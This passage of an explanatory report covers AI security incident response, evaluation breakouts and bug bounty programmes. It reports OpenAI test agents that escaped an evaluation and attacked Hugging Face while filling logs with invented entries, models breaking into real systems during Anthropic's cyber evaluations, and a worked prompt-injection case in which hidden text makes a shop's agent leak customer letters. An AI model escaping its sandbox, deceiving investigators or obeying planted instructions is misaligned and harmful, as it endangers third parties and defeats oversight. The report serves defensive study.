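Weak signals also become stronger when software adds them up over time. Suppose the million prompts come from 50,000 customers who send 20 each. If false alarms fall at random, the chance that a harmless customer triggers the text detector three or more times is about one in 900,000, so the group should expect no such customer in a typical week. Someone who is refining an attack may trigger it a dozen times. In practice false alarms cluster, because a customer with an unusual writing style will trigger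 the detector repeatedly. Counting alarms by document works better than counting by customer against hidden instructions, since each customer may have opened the supplier's manual only once.

### An incident on the shop's agent

On a Thursday in June, the shop switches on an alert for emails to anyone except the customer in the conversation. It goes off at 14:10. An analyst opens the session record and declares an incident after finding a supplier's manual with a line of white text, followed by an email forwarding a customer's letter to an outside address.

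CoSAI builds its framework on NIST's standard guidance for incident response, and any security team would recognize the order of the steps. But CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that traditional plans don't cover agents. The shop's case partly supports this, because several of the usual steps either don't work or have to mean something different.

**Containing the attack.** Under an ordinary plan, defenders would isolate the infected computer and block the attacker's network address. CoSAI notes that neither step helps when the attack arrives as natural language. No computer in the shop is infected, and the emails leave from the shop's own server. CoSAI also suggests throttling, which means limiting the number of requests a model accepts. Throttling works well against model extraction, which takes many queries, but here a single email is enough to leak a letter, so the engineer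 disconnects the email tool completely.

The framework's containment steps depend on the system's design. It recommends disabling tools for agents, quarantining data sources for systems that look up documents, and resetting memory for systems that remember earlier conversations. The shop's agent uses tools and looks up documents, so the engineer also blocks the supplier folder. The agent can still answer questions about orders, while staff send return labels by hand.

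The engineer can take these steps quickly only if they don't have to ask for permission. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and engineers do the work. The shop's inventory already names an engineer who may switch the agent off at any hour.

**Preserving the evidence.** The shop can disconnect a tool immediately, because doing so destroys no evidence. CoSAI's framework puts forensic copies before containment, but following that order literally would let the agent keep sending letters while someone copied files. After disconnecting the tool, the shop makes its copies before anyone deletes the manual or rewrites the prompt. It saves the session records, the supplier folder, the system prompt, the tool settings and the model file, and notes who changed what and when.

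**Revoking credentials.** The team cancels the keys for the email tool and the document store and issues new ones. The supplier never needed these keys, but one might have appeared in a prompt or a reply, and replacing them is faster than proving that none did. The developers' test copy has its own email key, which the team has to cancel separately. The team then checks the email service's records for use of the old keys from an unfamiliar address.

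**Finding what the attack affected.** The supplier saved the manual nine days earlier, and the agent has since had 13,500 conversations, at 1,500 a day. The log of retrieved text shows that it opened the manual in 400 of them, and the tool calls show that it emailed letters to the outside address in 22. Without the log of retrieved text, the team would have to treat all 13,500 conversations as suspect.

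Investigators of an ordinary break-in would concentrate on the 22 letters. CoSAI also wants the team to find out which decisions the compromised model influenced. The team therefore has to check the other 378 conversations for wrong return addresses or refunds the shop never meant to promise. It also has to keep all 400 conversations out of the next round of training, or the model may learn from the attack. Finally, it has to run the same search on any other agent in the group that reads the supplier folder.

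The team then tells the 22 customers. The shop's lawyers have to work out which authorities to notify and how soon, because deadlines differ between countries and industries. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.

**Restoring the service.** After removing malicious software, a team can compare a computer with a clean copy. CoSAI says that a team needs to check an AI system's behaviour over time instead. The shop first changes the email tool so that it accepts only the current customer's address. It then adds the hidden instruction to its test suite and runs it on a copy of the agent to check that no email goes to a stranger.

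The agent gets its abilities back in stages, as the framework recommends. It can send return labels again on Friday, but it can't read the supplier folder until someone is checking new files before they are added. For the next two weeks, a person reviews every alert, including those where only one alarm went off. If the false-alarm rates above applied to each conversation, there would be about 16 alerts a day, which one analyst could handle.

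CoSAI suggests reviewing an incident within one to two weeks to look for weaknesses in the system, without blaming individuals. It also recommends quarterly rehearsals. The shop might have discovered in a rehearsal that nobody knew about the test copy's key. A company that rents its model should use rehearsals to check whom it would call at the developer. CoSAI warns that an ordinary support desk won't recognise inconsistent output from a model as a security incident.

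### How Hugging Face noticed and responded

In July 2026, the OpenAI test agents that had got out of an evaluation spent several days attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

Hugging Face says its AI helped to detect the intrusion. A language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. The retail group's example uses the same method. It was necessary here because, according to SANS, each of the agents' early probes fell below the level at which Hugging Face's system would escalate an alert.

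However, the alarm doesn't seem to have reached anyone at first. *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not* (Fazio, 2026) summarises a more detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. According to Fazio, the software correctly concluded from the signals that a break-in was under way, but filed the result as routine and alerted nobody. Fazio works for a company that sells security software, but Hugging Face's own list of repairs fits his description. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, and the repairs include a change to its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

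Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) summarises a review of the incident by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The intrusion lasted about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. If an alert had reached someone during the reconnaissance, Hugging Face could have had a day or more to respond before the final day. The company contained the intrusion without outside notice, before OpenAI contacted it.

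The responders closed the flaw that had let the agents in, removed them from the affected systems and rebuilt the compromised machines. They revoked and replaced the credentials involved, then began replacing others as a precaution. They found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets. Hugging Face also called in outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

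To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises choosing and checking such a model before an incident.

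Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the advice serves its interests. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach*, from another security vendor, notes that some readers dismissed the disclosure as an advertisement. Still, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells defenders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack data. Any team can test this in an afternoon by giving its usual model an old attack log. Teams can also arrange approved access with a provider, as Hugging Face has since done by joining OpenAI's Trusted Access programme.

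The review lists the signs by which responders recognized that they were dealing with an AI agent. The agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed clever moves with pointless commands, ran huge numbers of operations in parallel and left encryption keys exposed. It also filled the records with thousands of lines of invented log text. Help Net Security cautions that such signs may change as models improve.

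The invented text slows an investigation, because responders can spend hours on an event that never happened. SANS therefore prefers rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean over reconstructing the attacker's exact path. This restores the service, but the company still has to find out which data the intruder read. Database and credential system logs are better evidence of that than anything the intruder wrote.

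### Monitoring test environments like live systems

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI could have stopped the agents during testing, before Hugging Face had to detect them on its live systems.

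Anthropic found a similar gap when it reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins into real systems, spread over six runs and affecting three organisations. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and notified the organisations and Irregular, its evaluation partner, on 27 July.

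The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything, although in the most serious incident a model had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Two is a small sample, but it shows that a company running such tests can't count on its victims to raise the alarm. Deleting test transcripts after 30 days would also have erased the evidence from April. Transcripts of invented scenarios contain few customer secrets, so companies have much less reason to delete them early.

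In one incident, an outside defence worked quickly. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after a model had published it. By then, 15 systems had run it.

Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before a test, watched the logs in real time and reviewed transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards on its public versions, because the tests measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. Software can still monitor such a test by alerting a person, which doesn't block the model or affect its score unless that person stops the run.

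The retail group's text detector would be little use here, because nearly every prompt in a cyber evaluation is about an attack. Network traffic is a far better signal. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, one connection to an outside address is enough reason to stop it, and false alarms should be rare. Searching the transcripts afterwards is much harder, because even a detector that flagged only 0.1% of the harmless runs would have produced 141 false alerts alongside Anthropic's six real ones.

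Anthropic concludes that companies increasingly need to hold test environments, including those of outside vendors, to the same security standard as any other system their models run in, and the evidence from both companies supports this. Teams have usually relaxed controls on test systems that held nothing worth stealing, but a capable agent can do damage outside the test system, so defenders have to watch what leaves it as well as what gets in.

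The shop's developers may never run a cyber evaluation, but their test copy has real customer letters and a working email key. Its logs should go to the same store as the live agent's, and its alerts should go to the same people at the same hours. No customers use the test copy, so its email tool should allow only the developers' addresses, and an attempt to write to anyone else should page the engineer on duty.

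## What do ethical hackers add, and will AI agents replace them?

The online shop's engineers test the order page because they know customers open their letters from it. An ethical hacker who has never seen a diagram of the system notices a customer number in the web address and changes it. Outsiders find flaws like this partly because they don't know how the builders expected people to use the system.

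### What outsiders bring and what they lack

A company's assumptions also shape its automated tools. The agents in OpenAI's sprint worked from the company's own inventory and threat model. If the shop's inventory leaves out the supplier folder, an agent using it will probably never attack the folder, however good it is at finding flaws. A dishonest supplier would start there because the folder is the only part of the shop he can write to, and so would an ethical hacker with a supplier's test account.

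Outsiders also have a wider range of skills than any single team. Having more people helps because they notice different things. In Nasr and colleagues' contest between people and software, people did much better as a group than individually. Companies usually reach outsiders through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, which hosts a programme's rules and handles reports and payments. According to IT Brew, just over half of Bugcrowd's hunters are aged 18 to 24, and under-18s are one of its fastest-growing groups. Bugcrowd has recruited in gamers' chatrooms and on Reddit. HackerOne accepts children over 13 if a parent or guardian collects the money.

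A penetration tester is paid even if she finds nothing. A bounty hunter is paid only for a valid finding, and usually only if she is the first to report it, so a company can have hundreds of people looking and pay very few of them. Suppose the company offers $500 for a flaw, and a hunter has a one-in-ten chance of finding one in a 20-hour search. She would earn $50 on average, or $2.50 an hour, and will probably look elsewhere. Bounties therefore draw many hunters to famous products and to flaws that are quick to find. A contracted tester will work through the dull parts of a system because she is paid for her time.

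Outsiders normally lack the source code, the logs and any knowledge of the business. A hacker who gets the shop's agent to show him another customer's letter knows the attack worked, but he can't tell which check is missing, whether an alert went off or whether the printable version has the same problem. He may also misjudge the damage, because a list of order numbers looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the warehouse hands over parcels to whoever quotes one.

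The rules bar ethical hackers from some of the routes that criminals use. Until May 2026, Anthropic's policy for security reports on its own systems (Anthropic, 2026) excluded social engineering (tricking staff), compromises involving an insider, and any system run by a third party, even one under an Anthropic web address. The reported misuse of Mythos in April came through an outside vendor's environment, so an ethical hacker would probably not have had permission to probe that environment.

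### How the main programmes differ

OpenAI has the longest public bug bounty record of any AI developer. It opened its security bounty in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 for flaws in its software, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. By then it had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in the third year as in the first two together. The higher maximum may have drawn more hunters, but by then OpenAI also had more products to attack and the hunters had better tools.

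On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards again. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the platform for programmers now has a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI then multiplies the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The top total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for researchers in the highest of five loyalty tiers:

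100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports a less extreme example from OpenAI, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three multipliers applied. A newcomer who proved the same flaw equally well in an older feature would get $34,500 before any loyalty bonus. Both examples are OpenAI's illustrations, and it has not said that it has paid either reward.

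In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for problems that can cause harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent, agents that take other harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. A hijack has to work at least 50% of the time. The victim's account must be the researcher's own test account, and there must be clear steps to fix or reduce the problem, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that OpenAI excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known. The maximum reward is $7,500, as SecurityWeek reported, which is a quarter of the new base maximum for a critical security flaw.

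The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them in private campaigns. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the programme's questions about dangerous biology. The prompt had to work from an empty chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

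Anthropic's programme has two parts, both on HackerOne. The security part was an unpaid disclosure programme until 7 May 2026, when Anthropic told researchers to send their reports to a bounty instead. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) says the company had already run the bounty privately. The other part covers universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. These classifiers are filters that check conversations for dangerous content. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the live model and its filters. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent,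 even after the company has fixed it.

In 2023, Google added AI criteria to its bounty for reporting ways its products could be abused. The rewards in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* ranged from $100 to $13,337. In October 2025, Google replaced that arrangement with a dedicated AI programme. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products.

Press reports seem to conflict on what Google's new AI bug bounty covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of somebody's email to the attacker. Google probably pays only for injections that do more than change the model's words. Base payments go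 up to $20,000 for such "rogue actions" in its main products and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Multipliers for quality and novelty can bring the total to $30,000.

Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants similarly requires an injection to affect the security of someone other than the person who typed it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a very different programme called 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks and other weaknesses in other companies' models.

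| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in its software and accounts | Unsafe model behaviour | Base up to $30,000 for critical flaws and $100,000 for exceptional ones; up to about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaked proprietary information, evaded bans | Jailbreaks, hijacks that work less than half the time, widely known issues | Up to $7,500 |
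| OpenAI biology (private) | One prompt that defeats a fixed biology test | Everything else | $50,000 |
| Anthropic security | Flaws in its software | Under the unpaid rules until May 2026: adversarial testing of models, social engineering, third parties' systems | Unpaid until May 2026, paid since |
| Anthropic model safety (by application) | New universal jailbreaks on biology | Narrow jailbreaks, software flaws | Up to $35,000 |
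| Google AI | Harmful actions, extraction of data, model theft | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, injections that only change the text | Base up to $20,000; up to $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot (2025 terms) | Attacks on the model that harm another user | Injections that affect only the attacker | $250 to $30,000 |
| Mozilla 0DIN (2024 launch terms) | Jailbreaks, injections and leaks in many developers' models | Flaws that don't involve a model | $500 to $15,000 |

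If the shop's agent were an OpenAI product, the letter flaw would go to the security bounty. The supplier's white text would go to the safety bounty, as long as it worked at least half the time. The forged medical certificate would probably earn nothing from OpenAI or Google, and of the programmes in the table, only 0DIN looks likely to consider it.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

In 2023, OpenAI said that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. This is still true of most jailbreaks. An engineer who receives the film-script story behind the forged certificate has no line of code to correct. She can add the story to the next round of training, but the bug hunter can return the next day with a story about a stage play. It is hard to say whether the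 second story is a new finding or a duplicate, and a company that paid for both would soon be paying for hundreds of variants.

Most jailbreaks also do little harm. OpenAI, for example, doesn't want reports of a model using rude language or giving out information that anyone could find with a search engine. Google doesn't consider a reward programme suitable for problems with a model's content, but it still encourages people to report them.

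The private biology programmes show that these difficulties can be solved when the harm is serious enough. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a fixed list of questions, so they can judge a jailbreak by whether it gets the answers. They pay only for a single prompt or technique that works on the whole list, which removes most near-duplicates. A successful attack also gives engineers a specific filter to retrain and test again. Whether a jailbreak counts as a discrete bug therefore depends largely on whether the company has defined failure in advance.

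This leaves a gap outside biology. Nobody has written a comparable public test for forging medical documents or coaching a stalker, and a jailbreak that works on only some of the biology questions earns at most a discretionary award. People can still submit such findings without payment. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) includes an open form for universal jailbreaks, but it too covers only biological threats. A hunter with a good jailbreak in another field gains more by posting it online, where it brings her followers, than by filling in a form.

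### Why an attack has to work half the time

OpenAI's 50% rule screens out flukes. Without it, a hunter could use a script to run a weak attack thousands of times and submit the one transcript where it worked, and a triager who tried it again would see it fail. Engineers also need an attack that works often so they can tell whether their fix has helped.

But the rule measures only how often each attempt succeeds, and the harm also depends on how many attempts there are. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a popular web page that 10,000 people's agents read. If the instruction works 5% of the time, it hijacks about 500 agents, but a report of it doesn't qualify. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches only ten people's agents qualifies, though it hijacks about six. Even against a single target, an attack with a 5% success rate has about a 95% chance of working at least once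 in 60 independent attempts.

In practice, hunters may need attacks that work more than 50% of the time. Suppose a triager runs each reported attack ten times and rejects it if it works fewer than five times. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will fail that check 38% of the time. To cut the risk of a wrong rejection to 5%, the hunter needs an attack with a true success rate of about 70%.

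The rule will also exclude more attacks as models improve. If OpenAI's training cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, the attack no longer qualifies for the programme, although a persistent attacker can still use it. OpenAI could then receive fewer reports and overestimate how much safer its models have become. It would do better to ask hunters for the results of 100 runs and pay according to the success rate multiplied by the number of people an attacker could plausibly reach. These reports would cost more to check, so this makes sense only for attacks with serious consequences, such as stolen email.

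### Machine-written reports

Paying only for valid bug reports works badly when reports cost almost nothing to write. Suppose a script uses a language model to produce reports at 50 cents each, and one in 200 is real and earns $500. The sender spends $100 to make $500, so they profit by sending as many as possible. If a maintainer needs 20 minutes to check each report, the 200 reports take about 67 hours to check, and the sender does none of that work.

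In 2026, a surge in AI-generated reports led Google to pause part of the bug bounty for its open-source software. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google warned of the surge in March and that some of the reports described bugs that did not exist. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions "are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

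Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain, meaning how it is built and delivered, and it pointed hunters to a scheme that rewards patches. Open-source programmes have had the most trouble, probably because anyone can paste public source code into a model and ask for bugs. Attacks on a build system take more work to demonstrate, so fewer people can fake them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty in January. ITPro reports that they once received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, and that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to "reduce the noise". Ending payment removes the profit from sending bad reports, but hunters who sent good ones also lose that income. Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*,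 experts suspect that AI-generated submissions were the cause there too, though Intel has not confirmed it.

Good reports can overwhelm maintainers too. According to Tom's Hardware, Linux maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" after AI-assisted hunters had pushed the kernel to a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release. Stricter rules about proof would not help them much, because they have too few people to write and review fixes. In March a group of companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, partly to deal with poor reports.

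Some programmes now make the sender do more of the checking. Anthropic's unpaid programme required a working proof of concept and reserved the right to close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI. OpenAI's 15% bonus for a good report also encourages senders to check more, although Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present its new rewards as a response to poor AI submissions. A proof helps most when software can run it. If a machine could test each of the 200 reports in the example and a person spent one minute on each result, the review time would fall from 67 hours to a little over three.

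Companies that receive vulnerability reports also use AI to sort them. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), from Wordfence, reports that submissions to the company's bounty for flaws in WordPress plug-ins have risen by 453% since October 2025. Wordfence's analysts now triage them with several cooperating agents. As with OpenAI's sprint, it is hard to find out how many real flaws such a system rejects, and here the finder is a person who may give up after one wrong rejection.

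A refundable deposit would reduce the incentive to send bad reports. At $5 a report, the sender in the example would lose $995 on the 199 bad ones and have no reason to send them. An honest hunter whose reports are right half the time would risk very little. But the deposit might put off a 14-year-old without a bank card, and bounties are partly meant to attract newcomers like her.

### Patch the Planet

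OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project that tries to send maintainers AI-generated findings without burdening them. OpenAI launched it on 22 June with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it. HackerOne and another security firm, Calif, help with triage and disclosure. The first participants included Python, Go and curl, which had closed its bug bounty five months earlier. Curl's maintainers evidently still wanted reports of flaws, as long as somebody had checked them first.

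The engineers start by asking the maintainers what they need. They then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws, reproduce the evidence for each candidate and compare it with the project's documentation and threat model, since a program may be designed to do something that looks dangerous, such as running other people's code. The engineers also remove duplicates, correct the severity and write patches in the style the project prefers. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to publish the flaws.

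Much of the searching went far faster than it would have by hand. Trail of Bits took less than a day to build a lab for fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. The lab had dozens of entry points, and Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would normally take at least several weeks. The team also used software to look for the patterns of flaws that researchers had already published elsewhere in the code. Two agents try to reject each match as a false positive, and others look for duplicates, before an engineer confirms it. The team also gave different implementations of the same protocol the same input, since one of them probably has a bug if their responses differ.

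OpenAI says the models still produced many false positives, and it stresses the importance of human review. It has reasons to praise both its models and its partner, but the project's design supports its claim about human review, because Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to the first phase. That phase covered 19 projects and had led to hundreds of issues and dozens of merged patches by the announcement. The web depends on thousands of open-source projects, so review on this scale can reach only a few of them. Reviewed patches can also remain unmerged, as the project's October figures show.

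AI has changed the work of Trail of Bits' engineers more than it has reduced the need for them. They spend less time searching and more time deciding which results deserve a maintainer's attention. A bounty hunter who works alone could do the same, but because she is paid by result, she benefits only if programmes reject or penalise unchecked reports.

### Forecasts about human hunters

Cris Thomas of Semgrep, which sells automated code-scanning tools, told IT Brew that he expects AI to change bug bounties within six months to a year. The worry is that companies will find their own flaws first and leave hunters with nothing to sell. Dave Gerry, the chief executive of Bugcrowd, which sells access to hunters, is more optimistic. He says AI lets hunters search "at a scale and a speed that we've just never seen before", and that the youngest ones are especially good at prompt injection and at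 building their own AI tools. Each forecast suits the business of the company it comes from. Wordfence, which uses both people and agents, does not expect AI to replace human researchers in the near future.

Several facts support the gloomier forecast. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026, 167 in April, around the time it began using Mythos, and 966 in September. Those counts include flaws from every source, so they don't show how many the AI found, but outside hunters are very unlikely to have become 12 times as productive in six months. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, three of them only days old. If finding flaws that early becomes normal, a hunter who looks at a new feature a month after its release will find fewer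 easy ones.

An episode at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for working attacks, is more ambiguous. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that one of OpenAI's models had found. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The model's discovery ended those teams' entries, but the withdrawals also suggest that several of them already knew about the flaw. If so, the model matched the best human hackers here but did not surpass them. However, OpenAI's models found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 23 years.

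Gerry's argument about prompt injection looks weaker than it would have a year earlier, because GPT-Red far outperformed people in OpenAI's tests. But those tests used prewritten scenarios, and hunters also earn money by thinking of new ones.

Ethical hackers use AI too, so the number of flaws that AI agents find doesn't show who gets paid for them. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, told Wired that he had submitted about three times as many bugs as a year before, according to AI Directory. Wired's *AI Agents Are Getting Better at Writing Code* counts Xbow, an AI tool, among the world's best bug hunters. Bounties pay for valid findings, whether a person or an AI tool produced them. They could therefore survive while most of the money goes to a few people and companies with good tools.

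The number of flaws created also matters. Suppose a company used to release 1,000 flaws a year, and its own agents now catch 80% of them before release, leaving 200 for outsiders to find. If AI also helps its programmers write five times as much code with as many flaws per line, the company creates 5,000 flaws, its agents catch 4,000, and outsiders still have 1,000 to find. How many remain depends on whether the amount of code or the agents' ability to catch flaws grows faster. The Microsoft figures can't show this because they count repairs, not the flaws that remain.

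The hunters most at risk are probably those who look for common mistakes in public code, such as missing access checks, since Ramp and Cloudflare already give that work to agents. Hunters who look for flaws that depend on how a business works should be needed for longer. To find the parcel trick with the order numbers, someone has to ask what the warehouse does with them, and the shop's code doesn't contain the answer. A company's own agents could learn it from internal documents, if someone thought to include the warehouse's instructions.

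### Why OpenAI pays outsiders more while it automates

OpenAI quadrupled its rewards for reporting security flaws while it was turning its sprint into a permanent operation run largely by agents. In the same announcement, it brought in Cathedral Systems, an outside firm that will test OpenAI's defences using OpenAI's own models. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* presents the partnership as a way to get fresh perspectives and the higher rewards as a way to attract individual researchers. The higher rewards suggest that OpenAI does not believe its agents find every flaw.

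The payments are only weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks about human hunters, though, because they cost it so little. Rewarding 200 reports a year at an average of $10,000 would cost $2 million, about as much as employing a small team of engineers. That would be worth paying even if outsiders found only one serious flaw a year that the agents had missed.

The old rewards may have been too low. Punto Informatico describes them as fairly low compared with competitors' and says that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. Hunters who can sell such a flaw elsewhere, or earn more by finding flaws in another company's products, need a better offer. Automation may push rewards up further, because once agents have removed the easy flaws, the remaining ones take longer to find.

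The bonuses show more about what OpenAI wants from outsiders. It pays 30% extra for flaws in recent features and is setting aside money for short campaigns on newly launched ones, which its own tests have had the least time to check. It also pays extra for a reliable proof, which saves its agents the step that held up the sprint. The bonuses don't depend on whether a person or a machine did the work. The share of rewarded reports that OpenAI's agents had already found would be a better measure of what people still add, and OpenAI could calculate it from its issue tracker.

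## Who protects outside researchers, and where do they report flaws shared by many models?

A bounty hunter works under a company's written invitation, but many people who test AI systems have none, often because they study problems that bounties exclude. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the long story about a film script will get chatbots to forge a medical certificate. She opens ordinary accounts with six AI companies and finds that the story works on all six models. She has probably broken her contract with each company and may lose all her accounts, and it isn't obvious where she should send the result.

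### Lawsuits, contracts and bans

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, set out the risks under US law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), companies can sue people who get into their computers without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates similar liability for people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unsettled how far either law applies to tricking a model with words. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI has already alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

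Outside researchers are much more likely to be banned than sued. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking. Companies can close accounts that break their terms, and Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Replacing lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars, and some companies also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

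In informal conversations, researchers said they had delayed projects, chosen milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared results only with close contacts. These conversations left out anyone who gave up before starting their research, and they do not show how often suspensions happen.

### What the US Justice Department promised

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm and with the results used mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owner doesn't qualify.

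The forged certificate involves no break-in and isn't obviously a security flaw. The bounty platform HackerOne argues in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, that the policy doesn't explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other non-security harms. HackerOne (2024) had asked the department to add them 18 months earlier, without success. The company sells AI red teaming and would gain from clearer rules, but its reading of the definition is right.

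The researcher is probably safer from prosecution than this gap suggests, because under the same policy breaking a website's terms isn't enough for a federal charge. The department concentrates on people who enter a computer, or a part of one, that they know is closed to them, and typing a story into her own account doesn't involve that. If she got the shop's agent to show her another customer's letter, she would be looking at data she knew was off limits, but the good-faith rule could protect her because she would have found a security flaw. The gap matters most for someone who gets past a real barrier to study a harm unrelated to security, such as a banned user who returns under a new name to test for racial bias.

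The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. Legal experts warned researchers that they can't use it as a defence in court and that it doesn't stop civil suits, Krebs on Security reported. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* describes a separate revision of the department's guidance on disclosure, but that guidance would not bind a company that wanted to sue.

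The department did support an exemption from section 1201 for people who test generative models for bias. Senator Mark Warner also backed it, according to Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024 because it found that most of the obstacles to this testing came from companies' control of their own platforms.

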